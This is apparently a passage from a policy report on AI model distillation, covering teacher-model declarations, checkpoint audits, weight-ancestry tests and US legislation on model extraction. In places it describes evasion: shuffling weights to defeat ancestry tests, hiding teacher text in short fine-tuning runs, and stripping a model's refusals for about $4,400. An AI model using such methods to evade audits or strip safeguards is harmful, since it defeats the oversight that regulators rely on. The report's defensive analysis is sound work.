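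This audit can't show how many dependencies developers left undisclosed. ModSleuth can find a teacher missing from a model's own documentation if someone recorded it further up the chain, but not one that nobody recorded. The counts also make secretive developers look good, because a model whose developer published nothing would have no known dependencies, while Nemotron 3 has 1,023 and SmolLM3 has 127.

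### What each method needs

A duty to declare teachers needs a definition of a teacher and a standard record. For the record to be useful for the rules on training, developers would have to name each teacher and its version, and state whether each one wrote, rewrote, graded or filtered the data. They should also state how they selected the examples, because keeping only correct answers is a simple form of RL, and whether teacher and student started from the same weights, because hidden traits pass most easily between such models.

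The developer also has to keep the training data itself. The Allen Institute for AI later changed the public copy of one Olmo 3 dataset, replacing some documents with a note that it had removed them. Anyone who now checks the model against the public copy is using slightly different data from the data it was trained on.

An auditor with the data and a series of saved checkpoints can test whether the records are true. Suppose a developer saves the weights at the end of each segment of training. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint, allowing for rounding differences. If a share f of the segments have false records and the auditor repeats k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

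1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the records are false, 50 random checks have a 39% chance of finding at least one false record, and it takes about 300 checks to reach 95%. But a distiller may use the teacher's text only in a short fine-tuning run, which random checks could miss. The fine-tuning for s1 took 26 minutes. The auditor should therefore repeat all the fine-tuning and sample only the pretraining. Repeating fine-tuning on a billion tokens of teacher text, as in the earlier example of a student below the compute thresholds, would cost less than $300.

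Repeating the training confirms which text the developer used but not who wrote it. A laboratory could label Claude's answers as the work of its own model. The saved checkpoints help here too, because they include the model from just before fine-tuning, which is the clean reference that DistillDetect needs.

Tests of weight ancestry check whether one model is a modified copy of another. Jang and colleagues list Nikolic and colleagues (2025) among several groups that have built tests for fine-tuned or compressed descendants, and distinguish this work from identifying the teacher model that generated another model's training text. One simple test, which requires both sets of weights, uses the order of the units inside a layer. That order is arbitrary, so similar units in two separately trained models should line up only by chance, while a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order. The investigator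 measures how well the units match, then repeatedly shuffles one model's units and counts how many shuffles match at least as well. That count gives a p-value, as in Chen and Du's test. A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units itself, which can leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a serious test has to realign them first.

Customer checks need genuine identity documents, and sharing logs requires competing providers to exchange details about suspicious accounts. Some tests on a released model need only the model and a list of possible teachers, while others also need the model's weights or an earlier version. The next table shows how these methods would do in four situations.

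| Method | Cooperative developer | Public dataset of unknown origin | Base model trained on the web | Laboratory that hides its sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and records | Works, with some gaps | Names the dataset but not its author | Gives the dates of the web data | False or missing |
| Audit of data and checkpoints | Confirms the records | Finds the text but not its author | Rough estimate of model-written text | Needs access it won't get |
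| Weight-ancestry test | Confirms the starting model | No help | No help | Finds copied weights only |
| Customer checks and shared logs | Can confirm what it bought | Logs may contain the same text | Almost no help | Catches direct use, misses bought transcripts |
| Test on the released model | Catches mistakes | May suggest a teacher | Lacks a clean reference | Best evidence from outside, but can't clear anyone |

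### A developer that cooperates

A cooperative developer can list the teachers it chose, so an auditor mainly has to look for mistakes, which are easy to make. For example, the Olmo 3 versions trained with RL directly from a base model inherit some code that a Qwen model had rewritten for an earlier stage, and their published descriptions don't mention it.

Good records of a model's descent would repair the rules quite well. The student in the earlier example used only 4% of the compute set as the threshold in New York and California, but its record would show that its teacher was trained with three times the threshold. A regulator could then ask for safety tests before release without working out how much of the teacher's compute to count. A developer that claimed its model had never gone through RL would have to add that its teacher had. If the teacher is a closed model, the record can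 include only what the teacher's provider has published.

### A public dataset of unknown origin

Suppose a developer trains a model on a popular set of reasoning examples that was published anonymously. The developer can honestly declare the dataset, and an audit will confirm that it was used, but neither the declaration nor the audit identifies the teacher model that generated the examples.

Sometimes tracing a model's descent requires checking how its data sources were made. Adhikesaven and colleagues linked DR Tulu to Claude because the public code for ScholarQA, one of DR Tulu's data sources, uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The link is probably real, although someone could have changed the default before generating the data.

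A provider could do better by searching its logs for the dataset's text. A long passage that matches a stored answer word for word almost certainly came from that answer, or both came from the same source. The provider would only have to confirm the match, without revealing which customer received the answer. The search fails if the provider has deleted the answer or the dataset's author has paraphrased it. An investigator then has to rely on watermarks or on tests of style and probability. For future datasets, an easier solution is to require whoever publishes or sells one to record at the time which models wrote it, because later nobody may know for certain.

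### A base model trained on the web

DeepSeek-V3-Base is an example of the third situation, because DeepSeek concedes that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The company could declare when it collected the pages but could not list everyone who had pasted a ChatGPT answer into them. An auditor could estimate, with a large margin of error, how much of the text a model had written.

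The other methods don't help much. No weights passed from OpenAI to DeepSeek by this route, and the customers who generated the text mostly had no connection to DeepSeek. Tests that compare a model with an earlier version are also hard to apply, because a base model starts from random weights, so there is no trained version from before its training on web text.

Developers could reasonably report the dates of their web data and a rough estimate of how much of it was written by models. Regulators could use this to judge arguments about RL, since a base model that learned from recent pages was probably trained on text from many RL-trained models. But it would make little sense to apply a teacher model's requirements to such a base model, because nearly every new base model would then face the same requirements.

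### A laboratory that hides its sources

If Moonshot covertly distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, as Kratsios of the White House alleged in July, a declaration form would have done little to stop it, because a company willing to use false accounts would presumably also file a false declaration.

An audit could expose it, but American regulators can't make a Beijing company hand over its data and checkpoints. They could require an audit before the company sells its model in the United States. That requirement would have limited effect on an open-weight model, because American companies can download it without dealing with the developer.

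Customer checks are more useful because they apply on the provider's side. If providers shared logs, a laboratory would find it harder to move from Claude to GPT after Anthropic closed its accounts. Neither measure stops a laboratory from buying transcripts from resellers. In that case, an outsider can collect evidence only by testing the released model, and these tests are weakest when the laboratory trained on hidden traces or finished by training on another model's text.

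So tracking descent works best for developers who would probably have answered a regulator's questions anyway. It is still useful, because some of those developers are companies with very capable models, but it doesn't address the campaigns that made provenance a political issue.

### How far back a duty should reach

One Olmo 3 model has 409 ancestors, too many for a regulator to investigate each time somebody releases a model. If every model had five teachers, eight generations would produce 5⁸ lines of descent, or nearly 400,000. Real family trees contain far fewer models because the same ancestors appear on many of those lines.

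The distance also matters for fairness. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super partly on PrismMath, a mathematics dataset. One of the models used to generate PrismMath was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. If DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models to make R1, as OpenAI alleges, then Nvidia's model also descends from OpenAI's, but it would be absurd to penalise Nvidia for that.

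A better rule would require each developer to record its immediate teacher models and datasets and link to their records. EU food law similarly requires a company to be able to identify its direct suppliers, but not the farm where every ingredient began. Anyone who needed the full history could follow the links. The chain would stop at any closed model whose provider published nothing about that model's teachers, so the duty should also apply to large providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

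Extra safety duties should probably pass from a teacher model only to students trained directly on its outputs. A student's student may still be dangerous, but testing it is more reliable than guessing how much of the original teacher's ability it kept after two rounds of training.

### How much text makes a descendant

A rule that defined distillation by the percentage of training data that came from another model would sort the known cases badly. The DeepSeek text that so improved Qwen2.5-32B's mathematics amounted to only 0.024% of the tokens in that model's original training. If 0.03% of V3-Base's tokens had come from OpenAI's models by way of the web, a threshold between the two figures would classify V3-Base's accidental exposure as distillation and Qwen's deliberate training on DeepSeek text as independent work.

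Counting examples is no better, because 1,000 were enough to transform s1. A limit low enough to cover s1 would also cover many student projects.

A rule could instead count only text used after pretraining. This would separate DeepSeek's distilled students from V3-Base, but developers would soon use the teacher's text earlier to avoid the rule. Many already do so for other reasons. Olmo 3's developers had a Qwen model rewrite code for midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

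The most workable test is whether the developer knew that a model had written the text. Developers would have to declare text that they generated with a model, or that they bought or selected because a model had written it, whatever stage they used it at. They would not have to declare text from the ordinary web. Developers might then avoid asking their suppliers whether a model wrote the text, so the rule would have to require them to ask. The market for training data is large. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) mentions a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

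Models that helped select training text but wrote none of it need a separate category. SmolLM3's developers trained it on mathematical web pages chosen by a small classifier, which had learned from a Llama model's quality ratings. Llama's licence restricted the use of its outputs to improve other models, and Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether this covers such ratings. For a safety rule, a note in the record is enough, because SmolLM3 learned no reasoning or style from Llama's ratings.

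### Who has to prove it

A regulator that had to prove distillation before acting would usually lose, because the available tests make too many errors. Shifting the burden to developers wouldn't work either, because those who train on the web can't prove that they had no undeclared teacher, even if a test finds none. Requiring developers to keep records avoids both problems, because the regulator then has to show only that the records are missing or false.

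As introduced on April 15, the main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" by how someone obtains a closed model's outputs, and uses neither lineage nor records. Three kinds of conduct would qualify if the purpose was to train or improve another model: getting round access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that specifically prohibit such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match between the queries and another model's development schedule.

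This is a sensible way to avoid asking what happened inside a foreign laboratory, but the bill goes too far by covering any foreign person who carries out such an attack, wherever they live, and by making a breach of the terms enough by itself. A French university group that trained a small model on Claude's answers could therefore be covered if Anthropic's terms forbade it, while xAI could not be, whatever it did with OpenAI's outputs, because it is American.

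*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This would remove most of the problem, since the French group could use its own name. It would also stop providers from changing the scope of a federal law by editing their terms of service.

The bill would also create a public list of attackers. Critics cited by 何 say the government could add a company largely on the word of American AI developers, and they want it to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. As introduced, the bill forbids the State Department from publishing a developer's confidential information without permission, so a provider could supply the evidence against a competitor and then refuse to let anybody see it. An independent reviewer should at least examine the logs before the government imposes sanctions. A lower standard is fine for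 closing an account, because the owner can dispute the decision and the provider can reopen the account.

### The cost to open models

A rule that makes developers declare their teacher models can force them to admit to something they could be sued for. According to Jang and colleagues, the developers of OLMo 2 fine-tuned it on responses from GPT-4o. Tulu 3, another open project from the Allen Institute for AI, used preference data that included outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These facts are public because the institute documents its work unusually well. If a provider could use such documentation to sue, other developers would keep worse records.

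Some open developers already work hard to track lineage. For Olmo 3, the institute rebuilt several datasets with Qwen in place of Llama and removed reasoning examples that had involved Llama models. This shows that tracking is practical, but also that a strict rule would push developers towards the most generously licensed teachers, many of which are Chinese. Among outside sources, the four audited releases depended most on Qwen and OpenAI.

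A law could deal with this by barring providers from using declarations against research projects and small developers, and by reserving the heavier duties for models with dangerous abilities. 何 also reports calls to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. Without such protection, a register of teacher models would mostly burden the people who already disclose them honestly.

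### What governments have done

The House Select Committee heard Mahmood's testimony on Chinese AI on April 16. On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the model-theft bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which lists no vote by the full House. The next day, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that described foreign distillation campaigns, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

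The bill would give the government 180 days to identify attackers. Officials would then have to consider later attackers for the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations, and the president could block their property in the United States. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably inadequate against state-linked extraction on this scale, but that the bill should be narrower.

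Other proposals would help companies defend themselves. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) describes a bill that would let developers share information about distillation and other threats. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October on the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define a distillation attack, distinguish it from the ordinary exchange of open models, and then write voluntary standards. The definition might be the most useful part, because providers now use different ones.

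In August, senators introduced four bills on export controls and China's AI abilities, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The executive branch has mostly restricted companies and computing power. In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A rule that took effect on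 November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026).

Two House committees came closest to proposing a system for tracking descent. The House Select Committee on China announced their joint report on November 20 in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the select committee and of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warn that a developer can adapt and rename a model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees' recommendations include a standard for model provenance and an AI bill of materials, which would list a system's components.

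One of the committees' examples supports the proposal. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A bill of materials would have disclosed the base model from the start, and a weight-ancestry test could have checked that entry if Anysphere had given an auditor the weights. Neither would have revealed whether Moonshot had trained the base model on Claude's answers.

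### Rules on companies, access and abilities

The House committees also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, with narrow exceptions for federal use. This rule is much easier to apply than one about teacher models, because the developer's name is usually known. It also addresses concerns unrelated to distillation, such as a foreign government's influence over a supplier.

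Company rules still need to specify which of a model's descendants they cover. If a ban on Chinese models covers only models under their original names, an American company can rename one and sell it to the government. A ban on everything that learned from a Chinese model would include Nemotron and Olmo 3. A reasonable compromise is to extend the ban only to models with copied weights, which tests can identify fairly well. But a company rule doesn't take into account what a model can do, so it would not cover an equally dangerous American student model.

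Putting a developer on the Entity List doesn't guarantee that it will stop releasing capable models either. The House Homeland Security Committee says Zhipu is already on the list, and NIST has called Zhipu's latest release the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

Controls on access act before the text reaches a laboratory, so nobody has to look for traces of it later. Zhou describes a "preserved thinking" feature from Anthropic that stops customers from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic has also cited distillation in calling for tighter export controls. Limits on chips would do little to prevent distillation, because fine-tuning takes so little compute, but they would make it harder to train a strong base model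 and to run large amounts of RL afterwards. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

Rules based on a model's tested abilities avoid disputes about where it came from. NIST could establish how well Zhipu's model attacks computers without knowing which models' outputs it was trained on. Such tests have to include versions with the safeguards removed. Bot Mutiny reports that an estimated $4,400 was enough to reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Open-weight models also have to be tested before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards, but American regulators can't require a laboratory in China to submit to such testing.

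Where regulators have authority, a model's lineage can help them decide what to test. A small developer that fine-tunes a model on a frontier model's solutions to hacking problems might fall far below every compute threshold, and a regulator might never look at the model. If the developer had to name the teacher model and the subject of the data, the regulator would know to test hacking ability first. A wrong or incomplete entry would then lead to an unnecessary test or a missed one, which is much less serious than sanctions against the wrong company.
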